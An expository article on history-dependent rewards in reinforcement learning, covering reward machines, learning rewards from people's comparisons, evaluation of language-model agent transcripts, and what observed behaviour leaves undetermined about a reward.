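The agent therefore needs to remember one number per objective, its current weight. With 0.9 as the common discount, the reward for work stays at 0.3 and the reward for play is multiplied by 5/9 at every step. Here the agent could just track the time step, because both discounts are constant. If discounts depend on what the agent does, it has to update the weights at each step. A reward machine with finitely many nodes can only approximate the weights, since the weight of play takes a new value at every step. If the agent stored the raw history instead, the number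 of states would grow exponentially with the history's length.

This memory makes the agent stick to a plan, but the plan reflects only the preferences at the first step. Pitis suggests letting old weights fade. In one example, the agent's liking for play changes over ten steps until it values play only once every ten steps. With full memory, the agent plays once and then works forever. With a fading factor of 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every ten steps. Under the original preferences, this lowers the value only slightly, from 3.200 to 3.105.

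### Goals that memory cannot repair

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives keeping a promise as an example of a goal that reward functions can't easily express without carefully chosen features. One such feature is a record of the promise, which requires memory. But memory only helps with failures of the fifth axiom. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that a designer who writes down a Markov reward also accepts the other four. One of these, completeness, rules out treating happiness and justice as incomparable, and even perfect memory would not make them comparable.

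Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways to specify an objective by the policy orderings that each can express. One of them gives every complete trajectory a score and ranks policies by their average score. This is the ceiling for rewards that depend on history, because adding up such rewards along a trajectory also produces a score for that trajectory. A goal beyond this ceiling can't become Markov through memory. (The comparison covers only policies that choose by the current state, and Subramani and colleagues say that some of their results may change for policies with memory.)

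A Markov reward can express risk aversion in some cases but not in others. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider an agent that prefers a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists usually model this preference with a concave function of the total, such as its square root. Skalse and Abate prove that, for γ of at least 0.5, no Markov reward on the original states can reproduce such a function over all trajectories. If two Markov rewards rank all trajectories the same way, their returns differ only by a scale factor and a constant.

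To solve the problem in this case, the agent only needs to remember its running total. The reward for each step is then the increase in the square root of that total. With no discounting and starting from zero, the certain 5 is worth √5 = 2.24 and the gamble is worth half of √11, or 1.66. If the agent already has 100, the certain option is worth √105 = 10.25 and the gamble 10.27, so the gamble is slightly better.

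Even a reward on histories cannot express a penalty on variance, because variance depends on the whole distribution of outcomes and such a reward scores each history separately. Suppose a policy's score is its average total minus three times the variance. A policy that always totals 0 scores 0, and one that always totals 2 scores 2. A policy with an even chance of either total has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, so it scores −2. A reward on histories would have to score this policy halfway between the other two, but −2 is below both.

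If the state includes memory, a reward can still make the best policy for such a goal optimal. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. With the same penalty and equal odds, its best policy is to choose the opposite of what it received, which guarantees a total of 1. If the state records the first number, a reward for choosing the opposite makes this policy optimal, but that reward does not rank all the other policies correctly. Skalse and Abate argue that the ranking matters because learning algorithms seldom find the best policy in complex environments. If only the best policy mattered, a Markov reward would be enough for any deterministic policy on the original states, since it can make any such policy optimal.

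One could also doubt the goal, since someone with this variance penalty would choose a certain 0 over a gamble whose outcomes are all 0 or better. Other goals that no reward on histories can express are easier to defend. Suppose a robot has one sweet and two children to please, and wants the child with the lower expected reward to do as well as possible. Giving the sweet to either child for certain leaves the other with an expected reward of 0, while choosing at random gives each 1/2. A reward on histories again has to score the random choice between the two certain options, so it can't favour choosing at random over both. (If the robot tosses a coin that appears in its history, a reward can favour obeying the coin.) With many sweets, if the aim is to equalize what the children actually receive, remembering each child's total is enough.

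Subramani and colleagues give another example, in which an outcome must have at least a certain probability, but raising the probability further has no value. A hospital might want 95% of patients to get their pills on time and see no benefit in a higher rate. A reward for each on-time delivery would still favor raising the rate above 95%.

Preferences violate continuity if they set strict priorities, so that no amount of comfort, for example, can compensate for any loss of safety. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, represent such preferences with a list of rewards that the agent compares in order of priority. In their setting, optimal policies keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward.

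Skalse and Abate's last class concerns what the agent could do, even if it never does it. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". In a known environment, a designer can work out which states allow a return and penalize entering the others, so a Markov reward exists. But no single reward works in every environment. Suppose a robot walks through a door that locks behind it in one building but not in another. Until the robot tries the handle, its history is the same in both buildings, though it has broken the rule in only one. To tell whether it has broken the rule, the robot needs knowledge of the building that its history may not contain.

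| Goal | What the agent's state lacks | Does memory make the reward Markov? |
|---|---|---|
| Give exactly one pill | Whether it has given one | Yes, with one bit |
| Always move in the same direction | The last direction | Yes |
| Combine objectives with different discounts | Their current weights | Yes, with one number per objective |
| Maximize the expected square root of the total | The running total | Yes |
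| Penalize variance | The spread of possible outcomes | No, though it can make the best policy optimal |
| Reach a required probability and no more | The probability under the whole policy | No |
| Put safety strictly before comfort | Nothing; one number can't represent the priority | No |
| Always be able to return | Which moves the environment allows | No, but a Markov reward exists for each known environment |

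### Using the whole history as the state

A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that the state may always include the whole history. This reply is correct for preferences that satisfy the first four axioms. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step as the utility of the history with that step minus the utility of the history without it. These rewards add up to the utility of the complete history, so they represent the person's preferences exactly, even without the fifth axiom.

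With histories as states, however, the agent never visits the same state twice. It can't apply what it learns after one history to any other unless someone adds an assumption about which histories are alike, and even for the bedside robot the number of histories doubles at every step. Abel and colleagues say one reason to study Markov rewards is that a general history-based reward rapidly becomes harder to learn as histories get longer. Bowling and colleagues add that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward. The person faces the same problem as the agent, because their judgement of one history would not determine the reward for any other.

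The reply also weakens the hypothesis. If every history is a separate state, any deterministic behaviour is optimal under a reward that gives 1 for each step that follows it and 0 for any other. Saying that an agent maximizes some reward therefore rules out almost nothing. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes that much of the past work on rewards has been less about what they can express than about how they help computation.

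Bowling and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the designer's state includes a finite automaton's node. The fifth axiom then only has to hold for steps that also record the node. This gives the designer a test of whether a proposed automaton has enough nodes, much like Haskell's test for merging histories.

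## Learning history-dependent rewards from people's judgements, 2022 to 2026

A designer who has chosen an automaton with enough nodes may still not know what the person wants. A common way to find out is to show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and ask which is better. A program then searches for a reward function that explains the answers. Most of this work assumed a Markov reward, but from 2022 several groups dropped that assumption.

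### Comparing sums of rewards

The standard preference model adds up the rewards of all the steps in each clip. If the totals for clips A and B are R(A) and R(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. The learner adjusts the reward function to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

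Suppose a person compares the four plans in the pill problem and chooses according to this formula, using the plans' true values. This person chooses one pill over none 73% of the time and two pills over none only 2% of the time. A learner that uses only the bare state can adjust only the difference between r(give) and r(wait). If it is trained on every pair of plans equally often, the best fit makes giving a pill about 0.85 worse than waiting. Even with more comparisons, the fitted model predicts that the person chooses one pill over none only 30% of the time, and a robot that maximizes the fitted reward never gives a pill.

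### A memory learned from scores

Early and colleagues make the reward depend on a hidden state h, which changes at each step according to hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ). A trajectory's total reward is the sum of R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁) over its steps. The learner estimates the reward function R, the update rule δ and the starting value of h from trajectories labelled only with their total reward. It does this by minimizing the squared error of its predicted totals.

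The reward model uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent network. At each step, the LSTM updates its memory from the state and action, and a second network turns the memory into a reward. In the best version, the second network also receives the current state and action directly, so the memory only has to store information about the past.

An older design predicts the total reward from the final memory, and Early and colleagues calculated each step's reward as the change in the predicted total. On one task, this design had the lowest error in predicting totals, at 0.36, compared with 7.76 for a network without memory. But its step rewards were about as inaccurate as those of the network without memory, and roughly ten times worse than those of the best version. Totals alone do not determine when the reward arrived. A score of 1 for "give, wait" could mean +1 for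 the pill, or nothing for the pill and +1 at the end for having given exactly one pill.

When an agent trains on the learned reward, the LSTM sits between the agent and the environment. At each step, it updates its memory, attaches the memory to the state that the agent receives and calculates the reward. The agent therefore works on a learned version of the expanded state. Early and colleagues tested this on five tasks:

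| Task | When the agent earns rewards | What the state leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | A treasure zone costs 1 per step up to step 50 and pays 1 per step afterwards | The time |
| Moving | The treasure zone slides left and right | Where the zone is |
| Key | The treasure pays only after the agent has visited a key zone | Whether it has the key |
| Charger | The treasure pays more if the agent has spent longer in a charging zone | The charge |
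| Lunar Lander | A spacecraft must spend 50 steps on its pad, then take off and hover | Steps spent on the pad |

A clock would be enough memory for Timer and Moving, but rewards in the other three tasks depend on what the agent has done. Agents using the best version of the network came closest to the performance of agents with the true rewards and true memory, and outperformed them on Timer and Lunar Lander. With the other two LSTM designs, the spacecraft almost never learned to hover. Agents that received the true rewards but had no memory did badly, like the pill robot without its memory bit.

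The scores came from programs, because experiments with people are expensive. Early and colleagues point out that people find it easier to compare clips than to give exact totals, and that people label less data and make mistakes. To imitate mistakes, the researchers swapped some of the scores between trajectories. In nearly every such test, they had to swap at least 30% before the best network did as badly as the memoryless one with perfect scores. They also limited the memory to two numbers because they knew in advance that two would be enough. The results show that a network can find history dependence that someone has put there, but not how much of it there is in people's judgements.

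### The Preference Transformer

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used judgements from real people. They replaced the plain sum of rewards in the standard formula with a weighted one:

R(A) = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H, for a clip of H steps.

Each reward rₜ depends on the states and actions in the clip up to step t, while each weight wₜ depends on the entire clip, including the steps after t. The weights add up to 1. If the weights are equal and each reward depends only on the current state and action, this is the standard model up to a scale factor.

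The model is a transformer, a type of neural network that can relate each item in a sequence to the others. One part uses only the current and earlier items to produce the rewards, while another also uses later items to produce the weights. Kim and colleagues themselves watched pairs of three-second clips of simulated robots and chose the better one, 100 to 1,000 times per dataset. An agent then learned from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, using the rewards the model had inferred.

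They compared the transformer with a Markov network and with Early and colleagues' LSTM, adapted to learn from comparisons. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot walks through a maze. The locomotion tasks use a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker, and in Robosuite a robot arm lifts a cube or moves a can. Each average covers four datasets. Robosuite scores are success rates in per cent, and on the other tasks 100 is an expert's score.

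| Tasks | Benchmark's own reward | Markov network | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Locomotion | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robosuite | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

### Where the gain comes from

Memory alone probably doesn't explain these results, because the LSTM also has memory and beat the Markov network on only six of the twelve datasets. On one of the can-moving datasets, the LSTM succeeded 30.5% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the Markov network. The Preference Transformer differs from the LSTM in both its weights and the form of its network, so the comparison doesn't show which of these helped. Separating their effects would require testing a transformer with equal weights and a Markov reward with learned weights.

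Kim and colleagues also trained all three models on comparisons made by a program that added up the benchmark's Markov reward. A model needs neither memory nor weights to fit such comparisons. The Preference Transformer still averaged 50.0 on AntMaze, compared with 26.3 for the Markov network and 39.0 for the LSTM. Kim and colleagues suggest that access to the past helps the model produce rewards that guide the agent better along the way. Most of the AntMaze gain could therefore occur even if people's judgements did not depend on history.

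The locomotion results are more suggestive. The gap between the Preference Transformer and the Markov network was half a point with the program's comparisons and 21 points with people's. But most of the 21-point gap comes from one hopper dataset, where the Markov network averaged 11.6 and its scores varied greatly between runs. On the other three datasets, the average gap is about four points.

Most of the goals don't need a history-dependent reward. In AntMaze, the instructions were to prefer the robot that heads for the goal quickly without wandering or falling, and to mark down one that had fallen or was moving the wrong way. The simulated robot's state includes its position, posture and velocity, so a reward for single steps could cover nearly all of this. The walker's instructions penalized walking on one leg, which is a pattern over several steps. The clearest example of a goal that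 depends on history is from a separate demonstration, in which the hopper learned a double backflip from 300 comparisons. The reward has to reflect how many times the hopper has already turned, and an agent with a Markov reward failed to learn the trick.

In the main tests, the trained policy didn't receive the history either, only the current state. If the reward had really depended on the past, the policy would have lacked information it needed, like the pill robot without its memory bit. When Kim and colleagues added the previous step's predicted reward to the state, the Preference Transformer's average fell from 49.4 to 37.8 on AntMaze and from 83.7 to 76.9 on locomotion. They attribute the drop to the learning algorithm, whose settings had been tuned for Markov problems. The previous reward is also a poor record of the past. It is 0 after both "give, wait" and "wait, wait", so a pill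 robot could not use it to decide whether to give a pill next. The reward model itself uses at most the last 100 steps.

### Biases in remembering

A rating can depend on history even when the person's wishes do not. Suppose a robot carries out an uncomfortable procedure, and the patient's experience is −4 in the first minute, −8 in the second and −2 in the third. If the patient follows the peak-end rule and rates a procedure by the average of its worst and last minutes, the rating is −5. Without the third minute, the rating would have been −8. A history-dependent model fits both ratings exactly by assigning +3 to the third minute, and a robot that maximizes this reward will prolong the discomfort.

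Early and colleagues ask whether an agent should maximize rewards with or without such a bias, but leave the question to others. They argue that the model has to include the bias in either case, because otherwise the learner will mistake it for something the person wants.

A reasonable rule is that the robot should reproduce the dependence when the earlier event changes what the later one is worth to the person. For example, a second pill harms the patient however the question is asked. The robot should correct for the dependence if it arises only from the act of judging. One sign of this would be that the dependence disappears when the patient rates each minute as it happens. Holidays are harder to classify, because people remember them for years and may reasonably want a good ending. Overall ratings can't show which interpretation is right, because they fit both.

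The Preference Transformer makes this choice implicitly, since its agent learns from the rewards rₜ without the weights. Suppose clip A has rewards of 1 and 0 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and clip B has rewards of 0.8 and 0.8 with equal weights. The model predicts that people will tend to prefer A, because its weighted total is 0.9 and B's is 0.8, but the agent will prefer B, because its unweighted total is 1.6 and A's is 1. Dropping the weights is right if they reflect only what caught the viewer's eye, but wrong if they reflect what matters to the viewer, and in Kim and colleagues' examples the weights peak when the robot flips over or turns towards the goal. The comparisons constrain only the weighted totals, so they don't reveal which of the two the weights reflect.

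### Judging decisions instead of rewards

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people judge a clip by how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible, rather than by the rewards in the clip. For each step, this shortfall, or regret, is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), where V*(s) is the best expected return from state s and Q*(s, a) is the best expected return after taking action a there. A clip's regret is the sum over its steps, and people are more likely to prefer the clip with less regret, according to the same formula as before.

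Suppose an agent on a grid gets a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts that people will prefer each one half the time. The steps towards the goal have a regret of 0. Each step away has a regret of 2, because the agent wastes that step and needs another to undo it. The regret model therefore predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

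Identical rewards thus get different judgements. These differences don't depend on history, though they can look as if they do, because the regret of a step depends only on the current state and action. A Markov learner could fit the judgements exactly by learning the negative of the regret and treating it as the reward. This would do no harm in the same maze, since an agent that minimizes regret acts optimally, but the learned rewards would be wrong in a maze with the goal elsewhere.

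Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people, who watched clips of a delivery van on a grid. The participants had first learned what every event was worth in dollars, so the task had a known Markov reward. The regret model still predicted their choices better than summed rewards did, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where guessing scores 0.69. Neither model predicted individual choices well, since these losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57% and 54% for the choice a person actually made. But the experiment shows that people's choices can depart from summed rewards even when the reward is Markov by design, so such departures are weak evidence for a non-Markovian reward.

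Knox and colleagues also proved that the regret model is identifiable, in the sense that unlimited comparisons reveal which policies are optimal. The argument runs as follows:

1. With unlimited data on every pair of clips of a given length, the best-fitting reward reproduces every preference probability.
2. Those probabilities rank all clips by regret.
3. A clip has zero regret exactly when all of its actions are optimal, so the top-ranked clips contain only optimal actions.
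4. Together, the top-ranked clips show which actions are optimal in each state, and this determines the set of optimal policies.

The standard model has no such guarantee, and Knox and colleagues give three situations in which it fails:

- **People choose without any randomness.** Suppose a gamble either wins some amount or loses 10, with equal odds, and the safe option pays 0. People rank winning above safety and safety above losing whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10.
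- **Episodes can end early.** Adding 2 to every reward in the grid task leaves all comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged. Each step now earns +1, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever.
- **Clips last one step.** The comparisons then contain no information about the discount factor.

The proof assumes that the reward is Markov in the learner's state. It therefore does not apply to the pill problem on the bare state, where no reward fits, but it does apply once the state includes the missing bit. It also assumes that people recognize optimal behaviour when they see it, which becomes less likely as tasks get harder.

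### Learning a reward machine from comparisons

A neural network's memory is hard to inspect. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, instead learn a reward machine with an algorithm called REMAP. It follows L* in learning from a teacher's answers to queries. L* requires the teacher to give the reward after a sequence of events, but REMAP only requires the teacher to say which of two sequences ends in the higher reward, or whether they tie.

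REMAP therefore fills its table with unknowns, such as x for the reward after "give" and y for the reward after "give, give". Each answer adds a constraint, here x > y, and a tie merges two unknowns into one. Once the table is complete, REMAP builds the machine's nodes, and a constraint solver picks numbers that satisfy all the constraints. The teacher then either accepts the machine or returns a sequence that the machine gets wrong, along with the correct reward.

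The correct rewards are necessary because comparisons only give an order. In the pill problem, they show that a first pill is better than waiting and a second pill is worse. This is enough to find the two nodes, but not to determine whether the second pill is worth −5 or −0.5. The difference matters if a nurse may already have given a pill without leaving a trace. The robot should then give its pill only if the probability that the nurse gave one is below 1/6 when a second pill is worth −5, or below 2/3 when it is worth −0.5.

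If the teacher is consistent and can check a proposed machine completely, REMAP always finds the smallest correct machine, using a polynomial number of queries. Hsiung and colleagues confirmed this on 14 tasks from the office and Minecraft-like grids used in earlier work on reward machines. For N sequences, REMAP made about 0.21 N ln N comparisons, or roughly 1,460 for 1,000 sequences, where L* would need 1,000 rewards. If the teacher can only test the machine on random sequences, the result is probably approximately correct, and in the experiments it was exactly correct more often with more tests.

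All the teachers were programs. A real person would have to compare the last steps of two histories while ignoring how good the earlier steps were, and the biases described above suggest this is difficult. They would also have to give exact rewards for the counterexamples. Hsiung and colleagues leave handling inconsistent answers to future work.

### Feedback along the way

Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, ask how much feedback such learning needs. In their model, the person has an internal state, such as amusement or frustration while reading a text, that changes with the history and affects the reward. The learner never observes the internal state or the reward, only noisy feedback, such as a thumbs up, at some or all steps. Reward machines are a special case in which the internal state is the machine's current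 node.

Kausik and colleagues prove that a learner restricted to policies without memory can keep losing a fixed amount of reward per episode, however long it learns. Treating the whole history as the state avoids this, but the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. Their own methods learn the environment's transitions separately from the reward, since only the reward depends on history. The loss from learning the transitions is polynomial in the number of states, actions and steps, while the loss from learning the reward depends on how many kinds of internal state the designer allows for.

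The timing of feedback can matter even more, as in their example of a combination lock. The lock has four digits with ten options each, and it clicks after each digit if the combination is correct so far. Someone who listens for the clicks needs at most 40 tries. If the lock gives feedback only after the last digit, they may need up to 10,000. With feedback only at the end, the number of tries grows exponentially with the number of digits for every possible algorithm. With feedback at every step, one of the algorithms they analyse avoids this growth, but the methods that learn transitions and rewards separately have no such guarantee. The experiments by Early and colleagues gave feedback only at the end, as a single score for a whole trajectory.

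To learn from comparisons, Kausik and colleagues choose two policies from those that could still be optimal, and show a person the pair whose comparison is most uncertain. This keeps the learner from pairing a good policy with a terrible one, as it would if it chose the pair to make the person's preference as strong as possible.

These guarantees, like the method of Early and colleagues, require the observed history to determine the internal state, so they do not cover moods whose causes the learner never observed.

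### Judging the work of language-model agents

A language-model agent carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a search engine or a booking system. Its history is the full transcript of messages, calls and results, all of which the judge can read. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on their final answers and on whether they choose the right tools, give them the right inputs and make the calls in an order that satisfies their dependencies.

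*ASTRA* (2026) turns each transcript into a reward by scoring it on seven measures and taking their unweighted average, using an automatic pipeline without human annotation. Two of the measures check whether each round of tool calls makes proper use of the tool response just before it, so they are poorly suited to catching an agent that ignores something the user said ten rounds earlier.

Automatic judges often pick the worse of two transcripts. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,171 pairs of transcripts of the same task and tested whether reward models and general language models could pick the better transcript in each. The best judge was right 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. On the longest inputs, above 32,000 tokens (word fragments), several judges did worse than guessing.

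When the user changed the request partway through, weaker judges often favoured the agent that had completed the original plan. Whether a completed booking is good or bad in such a case depends on an earlier message, which the judges had but failed to apply. Judges also tended to overlook a safety violation at the end of a long run of helpful steps, and they gave credit for repeating a failed call unchanged.

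The correct answers in this test came mostly from other language models. Three models graded each transcript, and a further model check removed pairs with inconsistent verdicts. Two people then independently judged 291 pairs and agreed well with each other, but this does not show how often they agreed with the models. The results on the hardest multi-turn planning tasks are also imprecise, because there were only 73 pairs. GPT-5 scored 46% on them, which is compatible with guessing, while the best judge, Qwen-Plus, scored 69%.

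## How much of a reward behaviour reveals, with and without memory

Inferring what people want from what they already do would save them the time that comparisons and ratings take, but many rewards explain the same behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace this problem back to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether optimal behaviour reveals the cost function behind it. An observed policy that is simply optimal reveals very little about the reward, because a reward of 0 for everything makes every policy optimal.

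A maximum-entropy policy is better evidence about the reward, because the frequency of each action depends on how much better or worse it is than the others. From 2021 on, researchers worked out exactly what such a policy doesn't reveal about the reward.

### One free number per state

Suppose a person maximizes the expected discounted sum of the reward and λ times the entropy, or randomness, of their choices. Let V(s) be the highest value they can achieve from state s. An action's value is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], and the best policy takes it with probability

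π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ).

Taking logarithms and substituting for Q gives the reward:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

An observer with a long enough record can estimate π and the transition probabilities, but not V. Cao and colleagues proved that every choice of V is consistent with the policy. To show this, we can choose any number v(s) for each state and use the formula to calculate a reward. If V is the true value function for that reward and g = (V − v)/λ, the equation for V implies that exp g(s) is the average, over the person's actions, of exp(γE[g(s′)]). In the state where g is smallest, this average is at least exp(γ min g), so min g ≥ γ min g. Since γ is below 1, min g cannot be negative. The same argument in the state where g is largest shows that max g cannot be positive. So g is 0 everywhere, and V equals v.

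Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n degrees of freedom in the reward. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), Magnac and Thesmar established this in 2002 for the choice models used in econometrics. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and adds that the reward is also undetermined in any situation the policy never reaches.

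Behaviour leaves some numbers in the reward undetermined because a choice reflects the immediate reward and the value of the future together. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of someone who moves from A to B, who may have moved because they like B or because they dislike A.

### What memory adds

For the pill robot's bare state, the formula has one free number, which adds the same constant to every reward. This is harmless if the task cannot end early. But the person's reward needs the memory bit, which makes two states, node 0 before the first pill and node 1 after it, and two free numbers. With γ = 0.9, raising V by 10 in node 1 alone turns the person's rewards into a different but policy-equivalent set, meaning that both sets produce the same behaviour in this environment:

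| Node | Action | Person's reward | Policy-equivalent reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | give | 1 | −8 |
| 0 | wait | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | give | −5 | −4 |
| 1 | wait | 0 | 1 |

Under the policy-equivalent reward, taking the pill is unpleasant, with a reward of −8, but it brings relief worth 1 at every later step. The relief has a discounted value of 9, so the pill is still worth 1 overall. The memory bit that lets a reward function express the person's wishes also allows this second explanation of their behaviour.

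The formula applies to any product process, since that is an ordinary Markov decision process. With n agent states and m nodes, there are nm free numbers. If the reward can depend on the history in any way at all, there is one for every history. For an environment with 10 states, the counts are:

| What the reward may depend on, besides the action | Length of the task | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
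| The state | Endless | 10 |
| The state and one of two nodes | Endless | 20 |
| The state and the step number | Five steps | 50 |
| The sequence of one to five states so far | Five steps | 111,110 |

If the history also includes past actions, with two to choose from at each step, the last figure rises to 1,684,210. The proportion of the reward that behaviour leaves undetermined is the same in every row, and with two actions it is half. But to learn the other half, an observer now has to see how the person chooses after each history, and most histories may never occur.

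The row for the step number comes from Cao and colleagues' analysis of tasks with a deadline. The step number acts as a clock, which is the simplest memory one can add. They also proved that if the reward function doesn't change over time, behaviour under a deadline can determine it up to a constant. Only the immediate reward matters at the last step, so changes in behaviour as the deadline approaches help distinguish immediate reward from the value of future rewards. Five steps are enough to do this in a deterministic environment where the agent can stay at the start and reach every state within four moves. If the reward can vary with time, all 50 numbers are free again.

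A history-dependent reward can even explain a policy that ignores history. Suppose a nurse gives a pill with probability 1/2 at each of two steps, whatever happened before. A reward of 0 for everything fits this policy. So does a reward that gives −3 for a pill at the first step and, if the nurse gave that pill, +3 at the second step for either action. Without discounting, the two amounts cancel, so the nurse has no reason to favour either action at either step. A learner that assumes a Markov reward excludes this second reward before seeing any data, even though no record of the two-step task could rule it out.

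The two rewards make different predictions if the nurse's shift ends after one step. With λ = 1, the history-dependent reward predicts a pill about 5% of the time instead of half the time. But if the task has no chance events and always lasts the same number of steps, the free numbers only move reward between steps and change every complete history's total by the same constant. In that case, neither behaviour nor total scores determine the timing of the reward.

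### What other kinds of evidence leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out what remains ambiguous about a reward after unlimited evidence of various kinds. It lets the reward depend on the next state too, which adds another ambiguity. For example, if a patient swallows nine of every ten pills that a nurse offers, a reward of 10/9 for each swallowed pill and 0 for each refused one averages 1 per offer, and so does a reward of 0 for each swallowed pill and 10 for each refused one. The nurse behaves identically under both, so an observer cannot tell whether the nurse wants patients to swallow their pills.

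| Unlimited evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Everything except which actions are optimal |
| A maximum-entropy policy | One number per state, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shifts of reward between steps that change every run's total equally |
| Choices between lotteries over complete runs | The same shifts, and the scale of the rewards |
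| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Nothing about transitions that can occur |
| Comparisons of clips without noise | The scale at least, and in some environments everything but the order and sign of the rewards |

Noisy comparisons reveal more about a reward than perfect ones because the error rate depends on how much the options differ in reward. This holds only if people's errors follow the assumed formula exactly.

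When the reward has memory, the result for clips holds only if the viewer knows the node at the start of each clip. A clip that starts in the middle of the day may show a robot giving a pill without showing whether it is the first. If the viewer doesn't know the starting node, the comparison mixes the +1 with the −5. Showing complete runs avoids this problem but again leaves the timing of the reward undetermined.

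Skalse and colleagues also proved that combining two kinds of evidence narrows down the reward more than either does alone, unless one already contains all the information in the other. Within one environment, however, most kinds of evidence leave similar ambiguities about the reward.

### When the ambiguity matters

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish ambiguities that never affect behaviour from those that another experiment could resolve. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, for example, only changes their units. In their example of the second kind, an agent walks through a maze to square x by a shortest path that passes through square y. This path doesn't show whether the agent values only x or also values y. A maze with different walls can show that the agent values y, and another can show that it prefers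 y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four steps away.

The free numbers in V don't change how the reward ranks policies in the environment where the learner observed the person. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that every reward consistent with a maximum-entropy policy ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, provided that the person really follows such a policy and the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. The ranking is still correct if the learner is wrong about λ, but any other error in the model of behaviour can make it wrong.

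The guarantee no longer holds if the dynamics change. Suppose the robot moves to a clinic where its work ends with the first pill. Giving the pill is worth 1 under the person's reward, but under the policy-equivalent reward it brings a reward of −8 and the relief never comes, so a robot following that reward waits forever.

Small changes in the dynamics can be enough. Suppose a reward gives 21 for a swallowed pill and −179 for a refused one. An offer is worth 1 on average, as before, if patients swallow 90% of pills, but −1 if they swallow 89%. Skalse and colleagues proved that for every action whose outcome probabilities have changed, one can choose any average for the new environment and find a reward that gives it while fitting the old behaviour perfectly. Skalse and Abate measured the difference between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 and found that, after any change in the dynamics, two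 rewards that fit the same behaviour can differ by the maximum of 1. The same is true after any change in the discount factor, as long as the agent's actions affect what happens next.

These theorems describe the worst case, and the example reaches it only with extreme rewards. If the learner knew that every reward lay between −5 and 1, the drop from 90% to 89% could change the average by at most 0.06. The pill that lowers the reward by 8 is a more realistic concern, because it plausibly describes unpleasant medicine.

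### People who discount differently

All these results assume that people discount exponentially, by the same factor at every step. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt), describes people better. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards has a reward of 30. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, so it is better than staying at home. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

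Such a person's behaviour depends on how they handle the conflict. A resolute person keeps to the plan and exercises. A naive one buys the membership and then goes home, while a sophisticated one foresees this and doesn't buy it. A learner that assumes exponential discounting could explain the naive person's behaviour only by inferring that buying a membership is pleasant in itself.

Skalse and Abate proved that the behaviour of naive and sophisticated people again leaves one free number per state. This ambiguity can now matter even if the environment stays the same. Suppose a robot should act on the person's reward with exponential discounting, which would spare the person the reversal at the gym. Unless the person's discounting from one step to the next matches the robot's γ, some reward fits the person's behaviour perfectly but gives the robot different optimal policies than the person's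 true reward does. This holds in every environment Skalse and Abate consider where actions affect what happens next.

Discounting can also be mistaken for memory. A resolute person may act differently in the same state at different times, because they still follow the plan they made at the start. Their reward is Markov, but a learner that did not know how they discount could wrongly infer from this behaviour that their reward depends on history.

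### Three rules that fit the same day

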